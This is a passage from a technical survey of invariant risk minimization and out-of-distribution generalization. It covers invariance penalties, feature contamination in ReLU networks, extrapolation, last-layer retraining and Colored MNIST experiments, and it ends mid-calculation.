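The training procedure can matter even without any penalty. In *The Implicit Bias of Heterogeneity towards Invariance*, Xu and Gu (2024) studied matrix sensing, the task of recovering a matrix from linear measurements of it, for a matrix that is the sum of an invariant part and a part that varies strongly between environments. They proved that SGD on the heterogeneous data reaches the invariant part after a certain number of steps, whereas SGD on the pooled data learns both parts. The model is nonlinear in its parameters but linear in its inputs, so this positive result covers a case between linear models and neural networks.

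The optimizer's settings also affect which solution a network reaches. Adaptive optimizers such as Adam divide each gradient by a running average of its square, raised to an exponent that is normally 0.5. *When the Preconditioning Exponent Turns Negative* (2026) reports the best exponent at five learning rates in one setting. At every rate, the exponent that did best on validation data from the training environment was higher than the one that did best on average in other environments. At the highest rate, the two were 0.25 and −0.05. In this setting, neither the training objective nor validation within the training environment identified the exponent that generalized best.

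### Penalties that remove a feature and penalties that shrink it

Invariance penalties also differ in how they affect a feature that the network has begun to learn. Wang and colleagues analyse this in *From Objectives to What Models Learn* using Landau theory, a method from physics that predicts abrupt changes of state, such as the onset of magnetism, from the first few terms of an energy function. Their simplest model predicts wθX, where X is one input feature and w and θ are weights. The product β = wθ measures how much the model relies on the feature. Because there are two weights, training has a resting point at zero reliance, which can be stable or unstable.

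Four quantities describe the feature: a, the average of X·Y, is its predictive signal; m is the curvature of the loss; γ is how much the feature varies between environments; and μ is the strength of weight decay. One kind of penalty adds λ₂γw²/2, which is quadratic in the weights, and another adds λ₄γ(wθ)²/2, which is of fourth order. Wang and colleagues derive the final reliance exactly:

|β| = max(0, |a| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ))) / (m + λ₄γ).

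The quadratic penalty reduces the numerator, which reaches zero at λ₂ = (a²/μ − μ)/γ. The fourth-order penalty only increases the denominator. For example, with a = 0.5, m = 2.25, γ = 1 and μ = 0.2, the reliance is 0.133 without a penalty. A quadratic penalty of strength 1.05 reduces it to zero. A fourth-order penalty of the same strength reduces it to 0.091, and one of strength 100 reduces it to 0.003.

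Removing a feature at a finite penalty strength depends on weight decay. As μ approaches zero, the threshold grows without limit, because the model can reduce a penalty on w by shrinking w and enlarging θ, as it could in IRM with a free last layer. A feature with γ = 0 has no threshold, so a quadratic penalty never removes it. At strengths between the thresholds of an environmental feature and a more stable one, only the environmental feature disappears.

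Expanding the common objectives around zero reliance shows which kind each one is.

| Objective | What it compares or reweights | Predicted effect on an environmental feature |
|---|---|---|
| Matching means | average representation in each environment | disappears at a finite strength |
| Matching covariances | covariance of the representation | shrinks but remains |
| Variance of risks | loss in each environment (equal without the feature) | shrinks but remains |
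| IRMv1 | gradient for rescaling, within each environment | shrinks irregularly, with sharp drops at high strength |
| Group DRO | gives more weight to environments with high loss | shrinks to a plateau |

The expansion also shows that, for small β, IRMv1 penalizes every predictive feature, even one whose signal is the same in all environments. Its penalty on a feature is proportional to the average of c_e², where c_e is the feature's signal in environment e, whereas the variance-of-risks penalty is proportional to the variance of c_e. In the original Colored MNIST, c_e is 0.5 for shape in both environments, and 0.6 and 0.8 for colour. The IRMv1 coefficients are therefore 0.25 for shape and 0.5 for colour, while the variance penalty's are 0 and 0.01. Penalizing every predictive feature near zero agrees with the finding that IRMv1 learns nothing from scratch.

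Wang and colleagues tested the predictions in ReLU networks with one, two and three hidden layers, on data with one stable feature, one environmental feature and four noise features. The distinction between removal and shrinkage held, but the strengths at which changes occurred depended on the network, and behaviour at high strengths varied. Sample size also mattered, because even a perfectly stable feature has slightly different averages in finite samples, so mean matching penalizes it. At a strength of 100, this accidental penalty was 2.86 with 256 examples per environment and 0.05 with 8,192, compared with a weight decay of 0.2.

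An MNIST version replaced colour with a bright marker in the corner of the image. The label again depended on the digit with 25% noise. The marker predicted the label better than the digit did in four training environments, but its correlation with the label was reversed at test. The measure was AUC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Identifying every digit correctly gives an AUC of 0.75 on the noisy labels.

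In the first experiment, all four environments contained the same digit images. ERM had a test AUC of 0.22. Matching means raised it to 0.73 and cut the response to the marker to 1% of ERM's, with no loss in digit recognition. Penalizing the variance of risks did equally well, while IRMv1 damaged digit recognition earlier. In the second experiment, images of the same digit were matched in groups of four and each environment received a different image from each group, so it had a quarter as many examples. Penalizing the variance of risks then reached an AUC of only 0.55, at a strength that left 9% of the marker response. In several methods, stronger penalties destroyed the digit feature along with the marker. The second experiment is closer to practice because real environments never share the same images, but it changed the sample size as well as the images.

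The cleanest results in the paper use an "oracle" penalty, for which the experimenter supplies γ. With several features, γ becomes a matrix that also describes how their variations cancel. Suppose X₁ is the label signal plus a background shift, and X₂ is minus the same shift. Each varies between environments, but their sum is stable. Penalizing the features separately destroys the sum, while using the full matrix preserves it. None of the practical objectives reliably preserved it. Wang and colleagues state that observed associations in finitely many environments do not determine this matrix. Recovering it requires structural assumptions or causal knowledge. The theory therefore predicts what a penalty will do to a feature whose variability is known, but it cannot determine that variability, so the identification problem from the earlier sections remains.

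### Feature contamination

All the failures so far involve a feature that predicts the label in training. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports a failure that does not. In its first experiment, the right representation was available for a student network to copy from a teacher. The teacher was CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and captions that holds up unusually well under distribution shifts. The student had the same architecture but random initial weights, and learned to reproduce CLIP's representation of each training image. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on each model's representation, using ordinary data, and tested both classifiers on shifted data.

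Across six teachers and eight data sets, the students matched their teachers on data like the training data but fell well behind under shift. They closed only about half of the robustness gap between standard models and the teachers on the data sets based on ImageNet, and less on wildlife photographs and on drawings and paintings. Misleading correlations inside the teacher's representation cannot explain this, because they would affect teacher and student alike. Zhang and colleagues also cite evidence that CLIP remains robust when test-like images are removed from its training data. But the student's training images were still far less varied than the teacher's, and its objective did not determine its output on unfamiliar images. The experiment therefore shows that a good objective on the training inputs is not enough to reproduce the teacher's robustness, but it does not identify the mechanism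 responsible.

Their proposed mechanism comes from a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks trained by SGD with weight decay on the hinge loss, a standard classification loss. Each input is a weighted sum of many perpendicular features. The weights of the invariant features have the same sign as the label, so these features predict it perfectly. The other features are called background features. In training, their weights lie between 0 and 1 and are independent of the label. At test, their weights lie between −1 and 0.

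During training, many hidden neurons come to respond to nearly all examples of one class and almost none of the other. How much of a background feature a neuron absorbs depends on the examples that activate it. Examples from the neuron's own class add the feature's weight, and examples from the other class subtract it. Suppose the feature's average weight is 0.5 and the classes are equally common. In a linear network every example counts, so the total is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. In a ReLU network the neuron is inactive on the other class, so the total is 0.25. The neuron therefore accumulates the background feature at every step, even though the feature does not help predict the label.

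Zhang and colleagues proved that the neurons' total weight on background features ends up as large as their total weight on invariant features, up to logarithmic factors. The training risk goes to zero, but the OOD risk does not, because each neuron adds the invariant and background contributions before applying its activation. For example, if a neuron receives 1 from the invariant features and 1 from the background in training, and the background contribution becomes −1 in a new environment, the sum is 0. The neuron then outputs 0, and the invariant signal is lost. If identity functions replace the ReLUs, the weight on each background feature stays close to zero.

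This is a real difference between linear and nonlinear models, and invariance penalties do not address it. The background features are unrelated to the label in every environment and the network has almost no training risk, so it passes every test of invariance. The theorem requires the background weights to lie entirely outside their training range, so this is another failure outside the training support. It also covers only two classes, two layers and fixed output weights, but in simulations the effect persisted with other activation functions, adaptive optimizers and nonlinear labels. In deep image networks, Zhang and colleagues found neurons that respond to only a few classes, and red padding around images, unrelated to their labels, left visible traces in the learned features.

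Restricting the updates to the directions of the invariant features would fix this, but nobody knows those directions in advance. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that pre-training on varied data helps because it makes irrelevant features enter the representation linearly, without removing them. They offer preliminary evidence but no proof.

### What ReLU networks do beyond the training data

The student's behaviour on unfamiliar images depends on how trained networks extrapolate. Gradient descent favours some of the functions that a network can represent there over others. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the output of a trained two-layer ReLU network approaches a linear function along any straight line away from the origin, with an error in the slope that shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. The proof assumes squared loss and the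 neural tangent kernel regime. In experiments with networks of various depths, widths and learning rates, the outputs became nearly linear almost as soon as the inputs left the training range, and a straight line fitted them with R² above 0.99.

A ReLU network therefore extrapolates badly if the true function curves, as quadratic, cosine and square-root functions do. It can do well on functions that are linear along each ray, such as the sum of absolute values. Networks with tanh activations extrapolated well on tanh functions but on little else.

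Even when the target function is linear, the network needs suitable training data to extrapolate correctly. Xu and colleagues proved that it converges to the right linear function everywhere if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. In their experiments, the error was much larger when one coordinate never varied or some coordinates took only positive values. A linear model needs less coverage because its slope is the same for positive and negative values of a coordinate, whereas a ReLU network's slope can differ between them. Xu and colleagues connect this with misleading correlations, because a dataset in which camels appear only in deserts lacks some combinations of features, and therefore some directions.

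The theorem also gives a case in which training would not reach the predictor constructed by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which uses the environmental features only away from the training data. Suppose the mixing function is linear and a network in this regime learns to copy the outputs of the optimal invariant predictor on normally distributed training data. The invariant predictor is linear and the data cover every direction, so with enough examples the network copies it everywhere and never uses the environmental features. But real training uses labels, and using the environmental features to predict them lowers the training loss from the first step.

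## Applying the linear results to the features of a trained network

A network trained with ERM often learns the invariant feature even when its predictions rely on the environmental one. One possible way around the nonlinear problem is therefore to freeze the trained network and run a linear invariance method on the output of its last hidden layer. Only the last layer then has to be learned, so the linear theorems might apply.

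### The condition on the frozen layer

Write h(x) for the output of the last hidden layer, and suppose that it is linear in the hidden features:

h(x) = A z_c + B z_e.

A linear representation multiplies this output by a matrix M, which gives

M h(x) = (MA) z_c + (MB) z_e.

This is the form that Rosenfeld and colleagues assume in Theorem 5.1, with MA and MB in place of A and B. So with more than d_e sufficiently varied environments, every M that satisfies the IRM constraint with a non-zero classifier has MB = 0. The mixing function and the network's nonlinear layers affect this result only through A and B. The layer must also keep z_c separable from z_e, because no matrix can isolate z_c if the layer outputs only z_c + z_e.

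The theorem does not guarantee generalization to new environments if the formula holds only on the training support. Let h(x) = A z_c + B z_e + r(z), where r is zero for every training input. The method then chooses the same M as before, but in a new environment the representation outputs MA z_c + M r(z). For example, suppose the layer's two outputs are z_c + max(0, z_e − 3) and z_e, and z_e stays below 3 in all the training environments. An invariance method correctly selects the first output. If z_e is 10 in a new environment, that output becomes z_c + 7, and a classifier that uses its sign puts almost every example in class +1. More training environments help only if some of them have z_e above 3. Feature contamination can produce the same failure, because an unfamiliar background may switch off a neuron that was linear on the training data.

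Curvature inside the training support is less harmful, but it raises the number of environments needed. If the layer outputs z_c, z_e, z_e² and z_e³, a linear method must exclude three environmental features instead of one. The regression theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues covers this case because it lets the environmental features depend on each other in any way. But for a layer with 768 outputs and a representation of rank 1, the theorem requires more than 1,535 environments.

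### Evidence that a good last layer exists

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, tested the quality of ordinary features in a deliberately unfair experiment. They fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image network, with ERM on the training environments of several benchmarks, froze it, and trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from both the training and test environments. This classifier beat the best existing methods by about 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a whole network trained on all the environments, but fell about 5 points short on a few. The same procedure did not reliably work on the features from before fine-tuning, so the result is not simply due to the feature layer having enough outputs to fit anything.

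The new classifier was trained on labels from the target environment, which the invariance theorems do not require. The experiment therefore shows that a single linear classifier can work in all the environments, but not whether invariance across the training environments would find it. Rosenfeld and colleagues also fitted the best classifier for each environment separately and measured how well their directions agreed, where 1 means the same direction. The average agreement was 0.59 to 0.69 on Office-Home (photographs and drawings of everyday objects), 0.78 to 0.86 on PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) and 0.20 to 0.44 on VLCS (four photograph collections). Sampling noise may explain some of the disagreement, but these layers clearly contain many features whose relation to the label varies between environments.

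Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, reached a similar conclusion using Waterbirds, a data set in which 95% of the training birds appear on their usual background. Their ERM network had 73.8% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-class accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network's class scores for an image were also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone, as a linear layer would produce. They tested this only on the final scores and one artificial data set.

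Deep feature reweighting replaces the last layer with a logistic regression trained on a small held-out set in which every combination of label and misleading attribute is equally common. The misleading attribute does not predict the label in such a set, so ordinary regression tends to give it little weight. The method therefore needs no invariance theorem, but it does need balanced, labeled data that includes labels for the misleading attribute. On CivilComments, a collection of online comments, it raised accuracy on the worst group from 55.6% to 70.1%.

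Retraining the last layer cannot recover what the earlier layers failed to learn. In one test, each image showed a digit above a photograph of a car or a truck, and the label depended on the vehicle. When the digit also matched the label in every training image, the vehicle was hard to recover from the frozen earlier layers. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on images whose shape and texture matched different classes. Retraining the last layer on images whose texture was not a reliable cue to the class raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21% to 34%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81%.

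Some researchers had reported that retraining works even if the held-out set is as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, traced most of this effect to hidden balancing. One earlier success had used the Waterbirds validation set, which is more balanced than the training set, and another had given extra weight to examples that the ERM network got wrong. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority to majority examples between 0.05 and 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, with the total amount of data fixed. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. These experiments used ResNet-50 and BERT, an early language model, so they do not show how much retraining helps with today's much larger models.

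### Invariance methods on frozen features

Subspace recovery is closer to the linear theorems. Wang and colleagues ran ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov on the last hidden layer of trained networks, using the whole unbalanced training set and an environment label for every example. They treated each value of the misleading attribute as an environment, so the two environments in Waterbirds were land and water backgrounds. The average representations of waterbirds in these two environments differ mainly along the direction that encodes the background, which is the direction ISR-Mean is designed to find.

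The table compares worst-group accuracy with that of balanced retraining. The two ERM columns differ because each research group trained its own networks. CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which hair colour is the label and gender is the misleading attribute. The task in MultiNLI is to judge whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words are the misleading attribute.

| Data set | ERM, Kirichenko and colleagues | Balanced retraining | ERM, Wang and colleagues | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
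|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

ISR-Cov nearly matches balanced retraining on MultiNLI but is well behind it on the two image sets. Its last layer uses no balanced data, but the experiment still provides more information than the theorems assume. The method receives the background of every training image, which is the misleading feature itself, whereas the theorems assume only that this feature's relation to the label varies between environments. Wang and colleagues also chose the training epoch of each base network by its accuracy on the worst group of a validation set, which requires group labels. When they kept only 10% of the environment labels for ISR, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on Waterbirds.

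The implementation departs from the theorem too. ISR-Mean can find only one environmental direction from two environments, so Wang and colleagues assumed there was only one. For ISR-Cov, they tuned the number of directions. Both methods shrink the features along the environmental directions instead of deleting them. On frozen features from CLIP, the image-and-caption model, ISR-Mean raised the worst-group accuracy of an ordinary linear classifier from 53.0% to 71.8%, while ISR-Cov raised it only to 55.8%. ISR-Cov may have helped less because CLIP's features are unlikely to meet its strict condition on how the variances change.

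Rosenfeld and colleagues' domain-adjusted regression (DARE) weakens the condition on the layer. It assumes h(x) = A_e ε, where ε denotes the hidden features and the matrix A_e may change with the environment, while the label depends on ε in the same way everywhere. DARE first rescales and rotates each environment's features so that their covariance is the identity matrix. It then fits one linear classifier, constrained to assign equal probability to every class at each environment's average feature vector. Because the covariance of a new environment is unknown, DARE uses the average of the training adjustments there. It needs environment labels in training but no labels from a balanced or target distribution.

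The adjustment made the environments more alike, raising the agreement between the best classifiers for different environments to 0.64–0.71 on Office-Home, about 0.90 on PACS and 0.59–0.72 on VLCS. Rosenfeld and colleagues also proved that DARE has the lowest possible worst-case error when new environments may vary freely in the directions where the training averages varied and only to a limited extent elsewhere. In the simplest case, however, a model that always outputs 0 has the same worst-case error as DARE. For both, the worst-case squared error relative to the true score is (1 + ρ²)‖β*‖², where β* is the vector of true weights and ρ limits the average of ε in the new environment.

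The table below shows test accuracy averaged over the held-out environments. Every method uses the same frozen ERM features. DomainNet contains images in six styles. Reweighted ERM gives every environment equal total weight.

| Data set | ERM | Reweighted ERM | IRM | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 66.0% | 67.0% | 67.0% | 69.2% |
| PACS | 83.9% | 84.0% | 84.1% | 84.9% |
| VLCS | 77.9% | 78.1% | 77.6% | 77.7% |
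| DomainNet | 40.1% | 41.9% | 42.0% | 42.4% |

DARE gained about 3 points over ERM on Office-Home, 2 on DomainNet, 1 on PACS and nothing on VLCS. The classifier that saw target labels gained far more. IRM did no better than reweighted ERM, and its accuracy tended to fall as the penalty grew. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM's advantage over ERM comes mainly from the equal weighting. This fits the linear theorem, because each experiment had only three or five training environments, while a layer with 2,048 outputs can hold far more environmental features.

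### How linear the features of large models are

The success of a linear classifier on frozen features is weak evidence that the features are linear. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) points out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth quantity from a wide enough random network. In a simulation with two hidden features, linear probes recovered the features almost perfectly from a random network and two trained ones. But the hidden features linearly explained only about 20% of the variance in the random network's layer, compared with 78% in a network trained without weight decay and 99% in one trained with strong weight decay. How linear a layer becomes therefore depends on how the network is trained.

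The same researchers examined six pre-trained vision transformers, including CLIP and three sizes of DINOv3, an image model trained without labels. They generated simple scenes of four people and two animals, with 12 exactly known position coordinates, and drew them in two visual styles. In one style, the coordinates explained 21% of the variance of the layer's output in the medium-sized DINOv3, out of a possible 61%. Positions could be recovered more accurately from the largest DINOv3 than from the smallest, but they explained less of the variance in the largest (17% compared with 26%). The remaining variance is not necessarily due to curvature, because the scenes also varied in eight other properties, such as the direction each person faced. A low share therefore shows that the positions do not account for most of the layer's variance, but the layer might still be linear in all the properties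 together.

The change of style tests the other half of the condition, that the network must map new inputs to the layer in the same way as training inputs. A linear regression trained on DINOv3 features in one style predicted the positions with an average correlation of 0.91 in that style and 0.65 in the other. For an untrained network, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.23. DINOv3's directions therefore carried over in part, but these correlations were computed after adjusting for the average features of each style. Even when the predictions were also rescaled using half of the data from the new style, the regression explained only 16% of the variance when transferring one way and 31% the other, compared with about 82% within a style. Without rescaling, the predictions could be far worse than a constant guess.

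*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested whether pre-trained image models represent pairs of concepts as sums, a linear structure that would allow perfect generalization to new combinations. CLIP came closer for colours and DINOv2 for shapes, but none of the models fully had this structure. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) reports that the final layers of pre-trained vision transformers lose accuracy when the new data differ from the pre-training data, while intermediate layers hold up better. A linear method may therefore do better on an earlier layer.

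In language models, linear encoding is associated with better generalization. *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) studied relations between facts in 11 models. Related new knowledge tended to generalize better after fine-tuning when a linear classifier could read a relation's answers well beforehand, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to recall the facts was a weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.74. These correlations across relations do not establish that linearity causes the generalization.

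*A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) used linear classifiers on a language model's hidden states to predict whether the model's answers were correct. The classifiers did well when trained and tested on the same kind of task, but often failed when trained on other tasks, especially for long answers. Correctness was still linearly readable in the new task, but along a different direction in the hidden states. A last-layer method cannot find that direction from the old tasks alone, even by looking for invariance across them, though a few labelled examples from the new task might reveal it.

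## Experiments on constructed data sets

When an invariance method fails on the features of a real image network, it is hard to tell whether the cause is nonlinear features, too few environments, or a missing invariant feature. Constructed data sets remove much of this doubt because the experimenter chooses which features are invariant and knows the best accuracy an invariant predictor can reach. Most of the experiments below date from 2019 to 2023 and use networks that are small by today's standards.

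### The original IRM experiments

Arjovsky and colleagues first tested IRMv1 on linear data. Ten causes determine the label, the label influences ten effects, and the model predicts the label from all twenty variables. The noise levels depend on a number e, which is 0.2, 2 or 5 in the three training environments. The experiment had eight versions, which varied whether a random rotation mixes the variables, whether hidden variables interfere, and whether e changes the noise in the label or in the effects.

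IRMv1 estimated the weights most accurately in all eight versions, and in most of them its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. Invariant causal prediction rejected most of the variables, so it made large errors on the causes and small ones on the effects. It was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it assumes that the label noise is the same in every environment, which is false in half of the versions.

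The second experiment was Colored MNIST, with a small fully connected network and ten runs per method.

| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 closed about nine-tenths of the gap in test accuracy between ERM and a network trained without colour. The IRMv1 network was not perfectly invariant, since the relation between its output and the label still differed between environments at extreme outputs, where there were few examples. ERM's training accuracy was above 85%, the most that shape and colour together allow, so the ERM network must also have memorized some of the flipped labels.

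### Tuning on the test environment

*Invariant Risk Minimization* reports the accuracies, and *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a rival penalty, lists the settings that produced them. These settings did best in the test environment in a random search of 50 trials. They include 390 units per hidden layer, 501 passes over the data, a warm-up of 190 passes and a penalty strength of about 91,000.

Someone who applies IRMv1 to a new problem has no such data, and the obvious substitutes do not work here. On fresh data from the training environments, a predictor based on colour is right 85% of the time and one based on shape at most 75%, so ordinary validation would favour the weakest penalty. Holding out one of the two training environments would leave only one, and IRM needs at least two to compare. In the linear experiments, Arjovsky and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the penalty strength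 on the training environment with e = 5. The 66.9% on Colored MNIST is therefore what IRMv1 can reach with good settings, and a user without reversed data should expect lower accuracy.

The shape of the objective also makes good settings hard to find. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the objective for the two-bit version of Colored MNIST. With IRMv1 and two other penalties, the objective often rises along the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one. Gradient descent that starts from a trained ERM network can therefore get stuck, which helps explain why the length of the warm-up matters.

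### Why two environments were enough

Two training environments are far fewer than the counting arguments require. Each image has 14 × 14 pixels in two colour channels, or 392 numbers. For a linear representation of rank 1, Theorem 9 would require more than 783 environments. A network with two hidden layers of 390 units has about 306,000 parameters and one output, so the nonlinear version in Arjovsky's thesis would require more than 306,000 environments.

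These counts are sufficient but not necessary, because they allow for environments that differ in any way the inputs permit. In Colored MNIST, only the link between the label and one two-valued feature differs. The theorem of Rosenfeld and colleagues for the latent Gaussian model compares the number of environments with the number of environmental features, not pixels. Colored MNIST does not fit that model, but it has two environments for one such feature. Arjovsky and colleagues similarly explained that two environments should be enough when only the invariant representation gives the same expected label in both.

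IRMv1 also requires that shape not be too strong a signal, because it applies only the scalar test. The original Colored MNIST meets this condition, but the version altered by Kamath and colleagues does not. The network must also learn from shape and colour without memorizing individual images, which depends on the network's size and the amount of data.

### Shifts that favour IRM and shifts that do not

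The kind of shift also matters. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared how many examples ERM and IRM need under different assumptions about the data.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes but the expected label given the whole input does not. IRM has no advantage over ERM in this setting if every environment covers all the inputs and the model class contains the true relation. Both methods then converge to the same predictor. The number of examples that guarantees a risk within ν of the best grows like 1/ν² for both, and for large model classes the two numbers differ only by an amount that does not depend on the size of the class.

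When the label causes the environmental features or a hidden variable influences both, however, ERM uses those features even with unlimited data. Ahuja and colleagues loosened IRM's constraint to allow an average squared gradient of up to ε. In the linear setting of Theorem 9, they proved that a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² guarantees a solution equal to the ideal predictor multiplied by a factor close to 1. If ε is 25% of the largest value the theorem allows, the factor lies between 0.83 and 1.26. At 1%, it lies between 0.96 and 1.04, but the guarantee needs 625 times as many examples.

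This guarantee has two demanding conditions. It requires about 2n environments for n inputs, and the model class must exclude predictors close to zero, which would meet the constraint trivially. The theorem extends to labels that are polynomials of degree p in the hidden causes, but the number of environments then grows like n^p and the number of examples like n^(2p). With 10 inputs and a cubic relation, that means on the order of 1,000 environments. The extension treats products of the inputs as additional linear features and still assumes a linear mixing function. Ahuja and colleagues left nonlinear mixing to future work.

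The predictions were tested on four versions of Colored MNIST, with 1,000 to 60,000 training images and ten runs at each size. In all four, colour is a misleading cue whose reliability differs between environments.

| Version | How colour becomes misleading | IRM compared with ERM |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the experimenters keep mostly images whose colour matches the digit class; no label noise | similar |
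| Anti-causal (the original) | colour follows the noisy label | much better |
| Confounded | colour follows the noise that flips the label | better (45% error against 70%) |
| Hybrid | a mixture of the anti-causal and confounded versions | much better |

ERM still did poorly with more data in the last three versions. But in the confounded version, IRM was only slightly better than guessing, while the best invariant predictor has an error of 25%. That version is harder to learn because, if the two digit classes are equally common, colour alone is unrelated to the label. Colour indicates only whether the label was flipped, so a network must combine it with the digit to use it. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that removing this kind of correlation may take more examples.

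Ahuja and colleagues note that many real data sets labelled by people may contain no features that the label causes. These data sets would be more like the first version, where IRM gains nothing.

### Larger networks and smaller training sets

Even on the original Colored MNIST, IRMv1 succeeds only within a range of network and sample sizes. Its penalty vanishes once a network fits its training data. With constructed data, researchers can recolour an image to test whether a network's prediction depends on colour. In *Bayesian Invariant Risk Minimization*, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2022) trained networks with ERM and recorded the invariance penalty without applying it. The penalty rose as the networks learned colour, then fell to zero as they memorized the data. At that point, 60% to 70% of the test predictions still depended on colour. The penalty vanished sooner in wider networks and with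 fewer images.

Lin and colleagues then reduced the number of training images for the network with 390 hidden units. The table gives accuracy in the reversed test environment. The last column is for ERM trained on images without the misleading colour.

| Training images | ERM | IRMv1 | Bayesian IRM | No misleading colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 10.8% | 67.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% |
| 20,000 | 13.6% | 58.7% | 67.0% | 69.5% |
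| 10,000 | 18.2% | 35.6% | 66.4% | 67.0% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 26.2% | 60.0% | 64.2% |

The last column shows that the digits remained learnable at every size, so IRMv1 did not fail for lack of information about shape. Ordinary remedies for overfitting helped only partly. With 10,000 images and no weight decay, IRMv1 reached 95% accuracy in training and 22% at test. Stronger weight decay raised test accuracy to about 50%, the level of guessing, and at the strongest setting training accuracy also fell to 50%.

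Bayesian IRM estimates a probability distribution over last layers for each environment, whereas IRMv1 uses a single last layer. Its penalty is large if an environment's own distribution predicts that environment's labels better than the distribution for the pooled data does. Averaging over many plausible last layers makes it harder for the network to satisfy the penalty by fitting a small sample exactly.

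In *Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization*, Zhou, Lin and colleagues (2022) varied the width of a network with three hidden layers while keeping all 50,000 images.

| Hidden units per layer | 64 | 160 | 390 | 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 59.8% | 68.5% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Sparse IRM | 63.5% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| ERM, no misleading colour | 72.6% | 72.9% | 73.0% | 74.5% |

With 20,000 images, the accuracy of IRMv1 dropped by 27 points as the network's width increased from 160 to 640. Sparse IRM attaches a random on-off gate to each weight and limits the average number of open gates throughout training. Zhou and colleagues argue that the remaining network is too small to hold all the environmental and random features, so it has to use the invariant ones. They prove this for a linear model in which the limit equals the number of invariant features. That number is unknown in practice,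 but they report that the method is not sensitive to the limit.

The gain comes from combining sparsity with the penalty, since sparse networks trained with ERM reached only 15% to 24% test accuracy. The combination probably works because a network with fewer active weights cannot reach a zero penalty by memorizing the training data. Zhou and colleagues also trained a small network to recover the colour from the learned representation. It succeeded 89% of the time after IRMv1 and 50% of the time after Sparse IRM, which is no better than guessing.

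Both groups also tested ResNet-18, an image network with over ten million parameters, on two harder constructed data sets. Colored Object places objects cut from photographs on coloured backgrounds. CIFAR-MNIST joins a small photograph, which determines the label, to a misleading digit. Sparse IRM reached 87.4% on Colored Object, compared with 78.1% for Bayesian IRM, 72.5% for IRMv1 and 87.9% for ERM trained without the misleading feature. On CIFAR-MNIST the figures, in the same order, were 63.9%, 59.3%, 51.3% and 83.7%. Sparse IRM thus almost matched ERM trained without the misleading feature on Colored Object but fell about 20 points short of it on CIFAR-MNIST, a difference the theory does not predict.

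More recently, Du and Banerjee studied sparsity in *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity* because most versions of IRM have no explicit strategy for selecting features. In experiments from 2026, Wang and colleagues replaced colour with a bright marker and also found that the results depend heavily on the number of examples per environment. Guo, Zhang and colleagues found in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization* that IRM can do much worse when the misleading environmental feature is strongly correlated with the label.

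### Batch size and the choice of test environments

Differences between IRM variants are often smaller than the effects of the training recipe. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (Zhang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) compared seven variants on Colored MNIST. When each update was computed from 1,024 images instead of the full training set used in earlier work, the variants' average accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.4%, and the gap between the best and the worst shrank from 2.5 points to 1.1. The variant that trains the last layer instead of fixing it at 1 came last with full batches, but slightly outperformed IRMv1 with the smaller ones.

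Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to the randomness of small batches, which helps training escape poor solutions. This fits the finding that the path to the invariant solution leads uphill, but the experiment does not isolate the cause, because they also retuned the methods for small batches, and small batches give dozens of updates per pass over the data instead of one.

They also replaced the single reversed test environment with 19, in which colour disagrees with the label between 5% and 95% of the time. At the usual 90%, the best method was IRM-Game (a variant of IRM that trains a separate last layer for each environment and averages them), followed by Fishr and then IRMv1. When colour disagreed less than 40% of the time, the order was reversed. *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) had already used nine test environments and reported that only its own method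 kept the same accuracy in all of them.

A short calculation explains the change of order. If a predictor is right on a fraction A of the images whose colour matches the label and on a fraction B of the others, its accuracy in an environment with disagreement rate β is

(1 − β)·A + β·B.

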